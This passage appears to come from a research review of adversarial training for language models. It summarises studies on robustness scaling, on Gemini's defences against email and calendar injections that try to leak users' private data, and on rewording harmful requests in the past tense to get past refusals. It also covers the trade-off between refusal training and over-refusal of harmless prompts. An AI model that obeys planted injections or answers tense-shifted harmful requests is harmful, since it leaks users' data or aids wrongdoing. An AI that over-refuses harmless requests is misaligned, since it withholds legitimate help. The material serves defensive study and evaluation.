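A defence that fails might hold with more training or a larger model. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied this mainly with classifiers, using Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of the tasks were simple, such as detecting spam, and the attacks added a short string of tokens to the input.

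Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained on a mixture of the pool and clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on clean text usually held steady or improved. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation overall because each example requires more computation to process.

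How far this robustness carried over depended on what changed in the test:

- **A weaker attack of the same kind.** Training on GCG also protected models against BEAST, another method of finding a string to append. The protection grew in proportion to their robustness against GCG.
- **A stronger attack.** Training on random strings cut GCG's success against small models from above 95% to below 75%, but helped large models less.
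- **A different position.** After training on strings at the end of the text, large models also resisted strings placed 90% of the way through. No model reliably resisted strings at the beginning.

The last result is the most worrying for perturbation methods, because the attack algorithm stayed the same and only the position of its string changed.

Howe and colleagues also estimated whether attackers or defenders gain more from extra compute. Let D be the compute spent on adversarial training and A the compute an attacker must spend on each example to reach a 2% success rate. Their results roughly follow

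$$A\propto D^{s},\qquad s<1$$

If s were 0.5, for example, doubling D would raise A by only 41%, so an attacker who also doubled their compute would gain an advantage. Attackers had this advantage at every model size tested, and s was even lower when the test used a new attack or position.

The attacker's advantage is smaller than the exponent may suggest, because the exponent compares only how fast D and A grow. A defender spends D once, while an attacker spends A on every example. At a given share of pretraining compute, larger models also took more relative compute to attack. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it. That is a long extrapolation from classifiers and appended strings, and the researchers note that training methods that use less compute, such as CAT and LAT, might shift the balance towards defenders.

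### Adversarial fine-tuning of Gemini

Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google (2025) tested adversarial training on a much larger model in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. The attacks target an agent that reads a user's email or calendar. The attacker plants text there to make the agent send out private information from the conversation, such as a passport number. The attacker does not know the number or the conversation, so one injection has to work across many users.

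To build the training data, the team wrote varied conversations in which the agent uses tools. They then ran three attack algorithms (TAP, Actor Critic and Beam Search) against the model and used the results to seed a fourth method, which generated thousands more successful injections. To get an example of good behaviour for each injection, they warned the model not to reveal private data and kept only replies in which it ignored the injection and completed the user's task. The team trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples and also used adversarial reinforcement learning.

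The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of each algorithm's best injection on held-out conversations. The researchers optimised the injections separately for each model. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
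| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The attack success rate drops by an average of 47 percentage points, but the drop varies widely. Gemini 2.5 almost completely resisted Beam Search, which produces odd strings of tokens, even with the unfamiliar tool. TAP, which writes ordinary language, remained nearly as effective as before against the calendar tool.

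On a static test of 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%, even though the prompts used five tools absent from the training data. Shi and colleagues write that without the adaptive tests they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

Testing only with adaptive attacks can also understate a model's vulnerability. On Gemini 2.0, attacks optimised against eight other defences did at least as well as attacks made for the undefended model in 16 of 24 combinations. In the other eight, the attacks made for the undefended model worked better, probably because the defence gave the search a poor signal. A careful tester would therefore run both kinds of attack.

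In the calendar test, a simple warning in the prompt protected better than adversarial training. TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with the warning, 94.6% against Gemini 2.5 without it, and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5 with it. However, the warning forbids exactly what this attacker wanted, and it could stop users from deliberately sharing their own data. The researchers suspect that the warning would do worse against more complex attacks.

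The adversarial training's contribution is hard to determine because Gemini 2.5 was also a newer and more capable model, and the paper gives no results for a version without the training. The tests also reused the three algorithms that had produced the training data, so the attacks were adaptive but not of a new type. Shi and colleagues cite Gemini 2.5's high score on a public leaderboard as evidence that the training did no harm. The score is reassuring about general quality, but it doesn't measure how often the agent ignores legitimate instructions.

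### The past-tense gap

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tested a simple attack. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about how people had done such things in the past. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests, 57% after one rewrite, and 88% when the attacker could try 20 rewrites. The rate for R2D2, which had been adversarially trained on GCG strings, rose from 23% to 98%, so that training had given it little protection against a change of tense.

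These figures are based on GPT-4's judgments. With a judge based on Llama 3, the attack success rates over 20 attempts were lower but still high, at 65% for GPT-4o and 56% for R2D2. Future-tense rewrites worked less well than past-tense ones.

Researchers could easily close the gap once they knew about it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary conversations. When the refusals made up 2% of the data, the attack success rate on new requests fell from 74% to 24%, and over-refusal rose from 3% to 6%. At 5% refusals, the attack success rate was zero, but over-refusal reached 22%.

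Later models were still vulnerable to past-tense requests, but to very different degrees. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), a benchmark of 342 harmful requests, reports that the past-tense attack had a success rate of 25% against GPT-5, 57% against DeepSeek-R1 and 87% against Gemini 2.5. The benchmark used different requests and judges from the 2024 study, so GPT-5's 25% is not directly comparable with GPT-4o's 88%. For one small model, the attack's success rate was 43% according to one judge and 75% according to another.

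Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested newer models on 60 requests based on threats in West Africa, such as local fraud schemes. In English, switching from the present to the past tense raised the ASR from 38% to 83% for GPT-5.1, from 60% to 85% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 73% to 92% for Gemini 3 Pro. The models already answered many of the requests in the present tense. Some requests were fairly mild, such as questions about cheating in exams, and an account of how students used to cheat may do little harm. Tense still had a clear effect, especially on GPT-5.1.

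These models are from 2025, and the results may not hold for models from late 2026. Mukhopadhyay (2026) found in *PAST2HARM* that past-tense requests also worked on newer systems, but those were image generators.

### What a fair comparison would hold equal

To compare constrained perturbation with learned generators, researchers would have to train the same model by each method and attack both resulting models in the same way. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity, with the same definition of success, the same range of harmful goals and the same rule for combining attempts, and if the judge measures that quantity accurately. Otherwise, comparing them is like comparing the three-year survival rate under one medical treatment with the two-year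 rate under another.

Both methods should start from the same version of the same base model, because otherwise a difference between models could be mistaken for a difference between defences.

The compute budget should include the search for perturbations and the training of the generator, as well as the defender's training. AdvGame's runs could use nearly 100 times as many GPU-hours as MixAT's, and on faster hardware. Testing at several budgets would be better, because which method does better might depend on the budget. If a developer can reuse a generator on ten models, it would be reasonable to count a tenth of the generator's training compute toward each model's budget.

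Both methods should start from the same harmful and harmless seed requests, taken from a different dataset than the test requests. A generator should still be free to depart from its seeds, because this freedom is its main potential advantage over a perturbation search.

A model with a lower attack success rate but more over-refusal is not clearly better, as the past-tense fine-tuning showed. Researchers could tune each method until the models refuse the same share of harmless prompts and then compare attack success rates, or they could plot attack success against over-refusal over a range of settings. For agents, they would also need to match the share of ordinary tasks completed.

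The test should exclude attacks that resemble either method's training data, which may rule out GCG and PAIR. Translation, changes of tense and multi-turn conversations are better candidates if neither method trained on them. Some attackers should know how the defence works, some should be people, and every attacker should get the same number of queries against each model.

Many of the studies of chat models used only 40 requests, but detecting a drop in ASR from 20% to 10% with 80% probability would take about 200 independent requests per model. Separating a method's effect from chance would also take several training runs per method.
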